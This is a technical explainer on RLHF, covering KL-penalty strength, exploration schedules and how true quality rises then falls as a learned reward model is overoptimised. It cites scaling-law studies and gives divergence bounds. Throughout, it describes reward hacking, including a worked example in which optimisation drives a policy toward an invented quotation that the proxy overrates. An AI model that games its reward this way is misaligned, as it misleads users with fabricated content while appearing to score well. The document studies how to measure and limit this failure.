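# Scheduling exploration and KL-penalty strength when fine-tuning language models against learned reward models

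## The training objective and the quantities that can be varied

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. Developers use it when a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify, such as a helpful explanation or a fair summary. People compare pairs of answers, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Because the network only approximates human judgement, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse if training continues far enough, which researchers call overoptimisation.

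Two settings largely determine how far the model moves from its starting distribution. One is exploration, or how varied the responses it tries during training are. The other is the strength of the penalty for moving away from that distribution. A developer can fix both for a whole run or change them during training. Lowering a source of randomness or a penalty weight on a schedule is usually called annealing.

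### From comparisons to a trained policy

Training starts from a pretrained model, which only continues text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continuing the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush's name and then produces scraps of web pages. To address this, developers use supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict each response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

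The resulting model answers questions in the expected format and usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, the baseline for measuring how far later training moves the model. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy π is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution π(y) over responses y to a prompt.

Next come the comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, used human-labelled comparisons between model outputs as the reward signal for fine-tuning GPT-3. Between the labels and the fine-tuning stands a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score r(y). The standard way to fit it assumes the Bradley-Terry model of preference, under which the probability that a judge prefers response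 y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

A score gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the judge prefers the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the judge's actual choice, so training widens the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities or the loss, because the constant cancels in the difference.

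In the last stage, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training maximises this score, which is called the proxy reward. Experiments on overoptimisation also need a gold reward, which stands for true quality and is never used to train the policy. It often comes from a larger reward model.

Most studies use one of two optimisers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a value network alongside the policy to predict, at each token, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. PPO raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, but stops doing so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)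 has no value network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Both optimisers also work with a verifiable reward, which a rule or program computes. This reward is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert regards models in these domains as robust to overoptimisation, and many developers working in them have removed the KL penalty. A finding about schedules under a verifiable reward therefore may not hold under a learned one.

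### The objective and its optimum

If training maximised only expected reward, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from poor exploration and flawed reward models, which often accompany it. Better exploration would not prevent collapse, because even a perfect search ends at the same single response. A better reward model would not prevent it either, because people rarely want one answer repeated, however good it is. Korbak et al. concede that one might care only about the single best output in translation or summarisation, but reply that a full distribution also carries usable information about the model's uncertainty.

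The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for distance from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses that the policy generates. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average over those responses of log π(y) − log π_ref(y), measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference would rarely produce. The KL coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

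This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Writing out the divergence and taking out a factor of −β gives

J(π) = −β E[log π(y) − log(π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

The product π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) is positive for every response the reference can produce, but its values do not sum to one. Let Z be their sum, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this back in yields

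J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise. So π* is the unique maximiser, provided the reward has an upper bound, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) states. Lambert's *Lecture 10* describes π* as a reward-tilted reference, obtained by multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(r/β) and renormalising. A large β keeps π* close to the reference, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses.

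Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π* is the posterior. If r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at β = 1 the target is exactly the reference model conditioned on being inoffensive. The mathematics is older than its use on language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which includes a compact proof, notes that the equivalence was already known in work that treats control as probabilistic inference. This reading explains the penalty as part of the definition of a target distribution. It is much less help in choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues say it offers limited guidance on such settings. It also takes the reward as given, whereas overoptimisation begins where the reward is wrong.

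Since π* depends on r and β only through the ratio r/β, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. For example, the open-instruct training library uses a constant β of 0.05, according to Lambert, but how strongly that constrains the policy could vary from one reward model to another.

GRPO divides the reward by the group's standard deviation s but does not rescale the KL term, so in units of the original reward the KL coefficient is effectively β times s. When the responses to a prompt become more alike in score, s shrinks and the penalty weakens relative to the original reward. The effective KL coefficient can therefore change unintentionally during a GRPO run even when β is constant.

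The effect of lowering β toward zero depends on the type of reward. A binary verifiable reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the correct responses keep their relative proportions. The limit is the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. In his toy case, three of five responses are correct, with reference probabilities 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. In the limit these become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, and at β = 0.25 the correct responses together already hold 98% of the probability. Dymetman argues that a real network, which cannot represent the filtered model exactly, tends to concentrate on a few correct answers as β shrinks. With a learned reward model, even the ideal limit is bad, because scores are graded and all the probability goes to the highest-scoring response, whether or not its score is deserved.

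### Four controls that are easy to confuse

People use "regularisation" and "exploration" loosely for at least four settings: the KL penalty, an entropy bonus, the sampling temperature, and a limit on change from the most recent policy. These settings act on different things, so a schedule for one is not a schedule for another.

The KL penalty and the entropy bonus are the closest relatives. Entropy, H(π) = −E[log π(y)], measures how spread out the policy is, and some training objectives add a bonus τ H(π) with an entropy weight τ. Splitting the logarithm in the KL penalty shows how the two are connected:

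−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y)]

A KL penalty is thus an entropy bonus of weight β plus a term that rewards responses likely under the reference. The second term makes a large practical difference. With an entropy bonus alone the optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)/τ), and the reference has dropped out entirely. In effect the bonus measures distance from a uniform distribution over all strings of tokens, nearly all of which are gibberish. When an objective contains both terms, the optimum becomes

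π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+τ)) exp(r(y)/(β+τ))

Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty lowers the exponent on π_ref below one, which flattens the reference distribution and gives more weight to its rare responses. The bonus therefore makes the policy less sensitive to the starting model, and it also makes the policy less sensitive to reward.

Sampling temperature is a data-collection setting and does not appear in the objective J(π). The model produces a number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and sampling divides the logits by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities. Values above 1 give more varied responses. Temperature therefore changes which responses the optimiser receives, which can matter a great deal because an optimiser that works from samples has no direct evidence about a response that was never sampled. Lambert suggests an exercise in which a 1.7-billion-parameter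 model learns to reverse words under a verifiable reward. In this exercise, very low temperatures can make the samples nearly identical, which leaves GRPO nothing to compare, and very high ones can produce too many malformed answers. The average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) estimates the KL divergence only if the responses come from π itself, so sampling at a different temperature also biases that estimate unless the code corrects for it.

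PPO's clipping rule, which GRPO shares, limits how far the policy can move from π_old, the version that generated the current batch. Because π_old is updated with every batch, a long series of small steps can still end arbitrarily far from the reference. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that PPO has this step-wise regularisation in addition to any explicit KL penalty, and Lambert discusses the pair as double regularisation. He adds that clipping often has no effect, because many runs take a single gradient step per batch, and the policy still equals π_old when that step is computed. Other recipes take several steps. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for reasoning models, takes 16, and the Tülu 3 models used four PPO update iterations per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion.

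Recent practice separates these two constraints. The penalty toward a reference remains the most common form of regularisation in RLHF. Lambert reports that developers are dropping it in training with verifiable rewards, especially for agents that use tools over many turns, and are instead limiting drift from the policy that generated the samples. His own group's recipe for terminal agents, TMax, ended with β = 0 after a small KL penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward. This evidence comes from a setting where the reward is hard to exploit and long, partly outdated samples destabilise the updates, so it is weak evidence about how much penalty a learned reward model needs.

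### A worked example

Suppose the prompt is a request to summarize an article and only three responses are possible: a vague summary, an accurate one, and a polished one built around an invented quotation. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, because it has learned to score quotations highly and cannot check them. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −2.

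At β = 0.5 the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by exp(0), exp(2) and exp(4), which are 1, 7.39 and 54.6. The products are 0.70, 2.21 and 0.055, which sum to 2.96. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.236 for the vague summary, 0.745 for the accurate one and 0.018 for the fabricated one. Expected gold reward is 0.745 − 2 × 0.018, or 0.71. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following.

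| β | Vague | Accurate | Fabricated | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 46.0% | 53.5% | 0.5% | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 74.5% | 1.8% | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.38 | 13.9% | 82.3% | 3.8% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 3.5% | 81.6% | 14.9% | 1.11 | 0.52 | 1.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.99 | −1.96 | 6.76 |

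Proxy reward rises with each row down the table. Gold reward also rises until β is about 0.38, then falls, slowly at first. Experiments with real reward models have produced curves of roughly this shape, though the exact values may differ.

Let λ = 1/β, so that λ grows as the penalty weakens. Along the family of optimal policies, the derivative of expected proxy reward with respect to λ is the variance of the proxy reward under the current policy, which is never negative. The derivative of expected gold reward is the covariance between gold and proxy reward under the same policy. Weakening the penalty therefore helps as long as responses with higher proxy scores tend to be better. The turning point comes when the covariance reaches zero, which in this example happens when about one response in 26 is fabricated. Expected proxy reward keeps rising past that point, so monitoring it alone would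 not reveal the change.

The example also shows that the KL penalty and the entropy bonus have different effects. Replacing the KL penalty of weight 0.5 with an entropy bonus of the same weight gives an optimal policy that fabricates 87% of the time and has a gold reward of −1.62. Keeping the KL penalty and adding an entropy bonus of weight 0.5 raises fabrication from 1.8% to 9.1% and lowers gold reward from 0.71 to 0.40. The bonus spreads probability across responses regardless of why some are rare under the reference policy.

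Temperature acts earlier, by changing which responses the optimiser finds. If each summary is treated as a single token, the reference produces the fabricated summary once in a thousand draws on average at temperature 1, and there is a 37% chance that a thousand draws contain none. At temperature 2 it appears about once in 45 draws, while the accurate summary becomes more frequent by a factor of only 1.3. Here wider exploration mostly speeds up the discovery of the reward model's mistake. If the rare response had been excellent and the reward model had scored it correctly, the same change would have been entirely beneficial.

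If a run trains until it settles, its final policy depends only on the final value of β. A run that starts at β = 1, declines to 0.38 and then settles ends with the same policy as a run that held β at 0.38 throughout. Annealing β to zero ends in permanent fabrication, although it would be the right choice if the proxy could be trusted. A schedule can help by locating the turning point with little or no access to gold reward, or by steering a run that stops before it settles. A developer who sets a divergence budget K, the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, faces the same problem, because the best policy within a budget belongs to the same tilted family. In this example the right budget is 0.75 nats.

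A single value of β also does not suit every prompt. If the reference probability were one in a million for the fabricated summary and just under 0.30 for the accurate one, the best β would be about 0.16 and gold reward would reach 0.99. The same β gives a gold reward of −0.90 on the original prompt. Training typically applies one β to many thousands of prompts, so even a well-chosen value is too loose for some and too tight for others.

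No value of β raises the gold reward in the original example above 0.75, although a policy that always gave the accurate summary would have a gold reward of 1. Every tilt strong enough to suppress the vague summary also promotes the fabricated one. Closing the gap requires changing something other than β, such as adding new comparisons that train the reward model to score invented quotations lower.

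## How true quality rises and then falls as the proxy reward is optimised

In the three-summary example, gold reward peaked at 0.75 nats because the numbers were chosen that way. For a real reward model, the peak has to be measured. Using human judges for this is expensive because estimating the quality of many versions of a policy requires many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a large reward model so that they could measure gold reward as often as they liked.

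### A reward model in place of human judges

The gold reward came from the 6-billion-parameter reward model built for InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues had a policy answer InstructGPT's prompts, scored pairs of answers with the gold model, and always marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They generated 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy, usually a fine-tuned GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, against one proxy at a time and scored the results with the gold model.

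The experiments used two optimisers, PPO and best-of-n sampling. PPO ran without a KL penalty (β = 0) in all but one experiment. In best-of-n sampling, the policy draws n responses and returns the one with the highest proxy score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but still shifts the distribution of answers, with a KL divergence from the original policy of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

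They shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have unit variance. An average gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average. With both optimisers, gold reward rose and then fell while proxy reward kept rising.

### Two fitted curves and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that these two formulas fit the gold reward well:

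Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

The constants a and b depend on the optimiser and the reward model. They are written as α and β in the original paper, but are unrelated to the KL coefficient. Roughly, a sets how fast gold reward climbs at first, and b sets how fast the climb slows.

The gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero. For reinforcement learning the derivative is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b exp(a/b − 1). The gain returns to zero at log d = a/b, where d is e times its value at the peak and KL is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times its value there. For best-of-n the derivative is a − 2bd, and the same steps give the right-hand column below.

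| | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | exp(a/b − 1) | a/(2b) |
| Gold reward at the peak | b exp(a/b − 1) | a²/(4b) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 7.4 times the peak's KL | 4 times the peak's KL |
| Share of peak gain at half the peak's KL | 95% | 91% |
| Share of peak gain at twice the peak's KL | 92% | 83% |

For example, with a = 1 and b = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at 1.79 when d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and returns to its starting value near 148 nats.

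The last two rows of the table hold for any a and b, so a PPO run that stops at half or twice the ideal divergence loses less than a tenth of the available gain. The ideal divergence is harder to locate because it depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 raises it from 20 nats to 41, so a divergence budget that works for one reward model could be far off for a slightly better or worse one.

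The best-of-n formula has stronger support than the reinforcement-learning formula. Gao and colleagues proposed it from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement-learning formula after trying several on the curves they already had. That formula also has infinite slope at d = 0, so they don't expect it to hold near the origin. The finite-slope alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter. Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

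Both curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. By best-of-30,000 the answer was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

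### Reward-model size, data and policy size

True quality peaked higher with larger proxies. With the policy and dataset held fixed, a and b for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same value of a fit every proxy size, and only b fell as the proxy grew. If the formula holds, a larger reward model barely changes the early part of a PPO run but lets it continue further before quality starts to fall.

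Training the proxy on more comparisons also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimisation, although Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training for four epochs instead of one on the same comparisons did not help, but using four times as many distinct comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but described their evidence as weak.

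Policy size had little effect on when overoptimisation began, though one might have expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. However, the comparison covers only two policy sizes, and later experiments with other training methods do show differences between sizes.

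### Why KL cannot compare different optimisers

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to overoptimise. Best-of-n picks among responses the starting policy already produces, so its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. PPO builds each policy on the previous one, and with β = 0 Gao and colleagues observed KL growing roughly with the square of the number of steps. This makes d, the square root of the KL divergence, roughly proportional to training time, so the fitted PPO curve also approximates how quality changes over an unpenalised run.

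The difference arises because KL includes every change in the distribution, even those that don't affect quality. Suppose the reference policy uses two synonyms equally often and training leaves a policy that always uses the first. Each choice between them then adds log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the KL. Ten such choices in a response add 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000 does, without making the response better or worse. A well-targeted change, by contrast, can alter behaviour considerably while adding little KL.

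The two optimisers look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO starts with a larger gap between the two scores than best-of-n but eventually reaches a higher gold reward. KL is therefore useful for locating the peak within one training recipe, but a developer can't find the best KL with best-of-n sampling, which takes little compute, and then use that value as the limit for a PPO run.

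### A KL penalty that acted like early stopping

Gao and colleagues ran one experiment with a KL penalty, in which they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size, using several values of the penalty coefficient β. All the runs followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, and a larger β made a run settle at a lower divergence. Stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence would have given the same gold reward.

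The penalty raised the proxy reward achieved at a given divergence. Theory predicts this, because the tilted optimum has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence. But the penalty brought no measurable gain in gold reward, so it widened the gap between the two scores. This is why β was set to zero in all the other experiments.

If this result held generally, any schedule for β could change how quickly a run moves along the curve and where it stops, but could not raise the curve. A schedule could still be useful, because if the penalty held the policy near the right divergence, the developer would not have to choose the exact step at which to stop.

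The result may not generalise. Gao and colleagues had seen evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's drift from the starting point, even when β is zero. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they did not know why. The comparison was therefore between two forms of restraint, and a different optimiser might have produced a different result.

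Other regularisers may do more than stop a run early. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that penalising the size of the policy gradient gave higher GPT-judged win rates than a KL penalty.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy and solves it for the reward:

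r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the unknown term β log Z cancels, leaving a loss that contains only the policy, the reference policy and β. Minimising this loss makes preferred responses more likely relative to dispreferred ones, measured against the reference. The procedure never queries a reward model on newly generated text, which might seem to prevent overoptimisation.

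Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall anyway. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. They tried seven values of β for each. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with those in the dataset.

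Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of an epoch and then got worse as KL continued to rise. Since a developer would normally train for at least one full epoch, most of the training in those runs was harmful.

The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which has the same form as the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. These data therefore support a rise followed by a gradual decline, but they don't show which formula is right.

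Unlike in the PPO experiments, model size affected overoptimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL under the same settings and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no overoptimisation. Smaller models also relied more on response length, a simple feature that human raters tend to favour. Correcting the objective for length did not remove the rise and fall in quality.

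Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a dataset contains one comparison that prefers y₁ to y₂ and one that prefers y₂ to y₁, while a third response y₃ never appears. If the reference gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, every policy that also does so minimises the DPO loss. Such a policy can give y₃ a probability of 0.98 or never produce it, and the loss is the same. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, and in a small simulated task all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the training data. A learned reward model has a similar weakness because it must also score responses unlike any it was trained on.

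### Newer models and other kinds of reward

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart with current models. Its reward models are language models that compare two stories and pick the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The gold judge is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on Reddit users' votes for short stories. It labelled the training data for proxy judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The policies were trained with online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories and the proxy judge chooses between them.

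Between steps 320 and 460 of training a 4-billion-parameter policy against a reasoning judge of the same size, the policy's rating by that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating by the gold judge fell from 803 to 502. These are Elo ratings, computed from wins in pairwise comparisons and fitted separately for each judge, so only differences within one judge's scale are meaningful. The 301-point drop means that the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time. The size of the drop depends on the endpoint, though, since the gold rating was still 577 at step 450.

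Policies trained with judges that answered directly usually had higher gold ratings than those trained with reasoning judges, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of human-written stories. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of itself with 82.3%. This counts against the idea that validation performance determines how well a reward model withstands optimisation. With reasoning judges, larger policies peaked earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of training.

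Raychev and colleagues also varied β from 0.1 to 0.002 with a judge that answered directly. The smallest value gave the highest peak gold rating, 1122, compared with 357 at β = 0.1. The simplest explanation is that these fairly short runs were still on the rising side of the curve, where any restraint on optimisation lowers quality. The sweep can't test whether the penalty acts only as early stopping, because that requires comparing runs at equal divergence and the KL values were smoothed before they were saved. Raychev and colleagues advise against inferring a safe divergence from these values.

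The gold judge in this experiment has weaknesses. At one policy's peak gold rating, 94% of its stories opened with the same line. When a second, larger Qwen3 judge compared policies trained with the two kinds of judge, it chose those trained with direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases. In all of these studies, a high gold reward means agreement with one particular model, and human ratings might peak somewhere else. Gao and colleagues note the same limitation in their own work, where the set-up does not capture the further overoptimisation that any gap between the gold labels and what people want would cause.

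Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, rebuilt the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies, mainly to study how the best achievable gold reward grows with the amount of preference data. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy instead of training one, so their results do not apply to early stopping.

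The same pattern appears with rubric rewards, where a judge checks a response against a written list of criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that in its medical experiment, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. The proxy then climbed to 72% while gold declined, and by step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240. The gold score came from a different benchmark than the training prompts, so part of the decline may reflect the change of task.

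### Why the curve turns down

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues interpret their curves using a taxonomy of the causes of this failure, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed and averaging zero. Among responses whose proxy score is s, the expected gold score is

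E[X | X + Z = s] = s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has the same variance as the gold score, half of any gain in proxy reward is real. The rest comes from selecting responses whose scores the noise happened to inflate. The real fraction is always positive, so gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward, and this kind of noise can't make it rise and then fall.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leaves the region where the proxy was accurate. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes answers past the length where this stops being true. The fabricated quotation in the three-summary example is similar, since a response that the reference model produces once in a thousand draws would rarely appear in the comparisons.

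Gao and colleagues link these causes to the two constants. Proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and they attribute the difference between its slope and a to regressional effects. They attribute b and most of the decline to extremal effects. On this reading, a larger reward model has a smaller b because it extrapolates better, and retraining on fresh comparisons would help only with the extremal part. The attribution is plausible but indirect, since they didn't measure the reward model's errors on the responses where gold reward fell. They also note that the formula above may not hold if the noise has a different distribution.

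If a reward model's errors were purely regressional, annealing the KL-penalty coefficient β to zero would be safe, although true quality would rise less than the proxy reward. Extremal errors make true quality start to fall as optimisation continues, so it is worth keeping the final β above zero.

True reward does not always rise and then fall when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple example of a proxy that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks responses perfectly, so optimising it never hurts. The paper also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among samples, in which true reward can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. For the exact tilted policies, these cases depend on whether the covariance between gold and proxy reward stays positive, starts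 negative, or changes sign as β falls.

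## What a limit on divergence guarantees about true quality

Optimising the proxy within a divergence budget K can still harm true quality. The usual argument for a KL penalty assumes that the reward model is accurate on responses like those in its training data, and that a policy with a low divergence from the reference keeps producing such responses. Both assumptions hold on average, but overoptimisation can come from responses too rare to affect either average.

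### Two averages that hide rare responses

Training comparisons usually come from the reference policy or a model close to it. With enough comparisons, the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses becomes small. But this mean weights each response by its probability under the reference policy. In the three-summary example, the reward model's only mistake was to overrate the fabricated summary by 4. That squared error of 16 occurs once in a thousand draws, so the mean squared error is 0.016. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.96, so the reward model looks excellent by both measures.

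KL divergence is also a mean. Suppose the reference gives some response probability q, and a new policy raises this to α while scaling all other responses down in proportion. The divergence is

KL = α log(α/q) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/(1 − q))

For a response that the reference produces once in a million samples and the new policy produces 1% of the time, this comes to only 0.08 nats, although the response has become ten thousand times more common. Producing it every time requires log(1/q), or 13.8 nats. In general, a limit of K nats allows a policy to switch entirely to any behaviour that the reference shows with probability at least e^(−K). At 20 nats, that includes anything the reference does at least once in 485 million responses.

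The penalty works well against gibberish, because every improbable token adds to the total. It is much weaker against a fluent response built on one bad choice, such as inventing a quotation, because that choice adds to the total only once.

### How far true quality can move

A low divergence does limit how much average gold reward can change, and the proof needs no assumption about the reward model. Let g(y) be the gold reward and μ its average under the reference. The derivation of the optimal policy π* showed that, for any policy and any reward r, E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is at most β log Z, where Z is the reference's average of exp(r/β). Putting g − μ in place of r, and a free positive number s in place of β, gives for any policy within K nats

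E_π[g] − μ ≤ sK + s log E_ref[exp((g − μ)/s)]

Now assume that gold reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, E_ref[exp(t(g − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t. Setting t = 1/s bounds the last term by σ²/(2s), so

E_π[g] − μ ≤ sK + σ²/(2s)

This holds for every positive s. The right-hand side is smallest at s = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ√(K/2), and the bound becomes

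E_π[g] − μ ≤ σ√(2K)

The same steps with −g in place of g show that gold reward can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either. Both bounds still hold if K is an average over prompts, because the average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, used a bound of this kind to explain why reward in earlier experiments grew roughly with the square root of KL. The bound depends only on the tails of the reward under the reference model, so no training algorithm can exceed it. A reward that always lies between −B and B satisfies the assumption with σ = B. Mroueh adds that most reward models are unbounded, because their last layer can output any number.

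As a safety guarantee, the bound is useful only at small divergences. If a policy is within 0.02 nats of the reference, its average gold reward can fall by at most 0.2σ, and within half a nat by at most σ. At 20 nats the bound allows a drop of 6.3σ, which would make the average response worse than nearly everything the reference produces. A tighter bound would need further assumptions, because a policy can reach this one exactly by tilting a normally distributed gold reward towards high or low values.

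Losses may also have a larger σ than gains. Aouad and colleagues plotted their 70-billion-parameter gold model's scores for 8,192 responses to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side, with skewness from −0.75 to −0.22. Four prompts are too few to generalise from, but a symmetrical bound based on the upper tail could understate the possible losses.

For the ideal tilted policy, the change in proxy reward has an exact formula. Since log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y)/β − log Z, averaging over π* gives one KL divergence, averaging over π_ref gives minus the reverse one, and subtracting leaves

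E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*)]

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives this result. For a normally distributed reward, both divergences equal σ²/(2β²) and the formula reduces to the square-root law, σ√(2K). The paper therefore overstates the conflict when it presents the result as disproving that law.

They also write the gold reward gained by optimising a proxy as the covariance, under the reference, between the gold reward g and the weight exp(r/β)/Z. A developer with gold scores for a sample of reference responses could therefore estimate where true quality peaks before training. The estimate covers only a limited range of divergence, because reweighting n samples produces a divergence of at most log n from the sample. It also describes an ideal policy. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared real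 methods with the ideal on a safety task and a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling came close, while PPO and GRPO gained much less reward at the same KL.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The bound on gold reward assumes light tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that any proxy that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy can rise without limit over the same small divergence. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a score above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−cx) for every c > 0.

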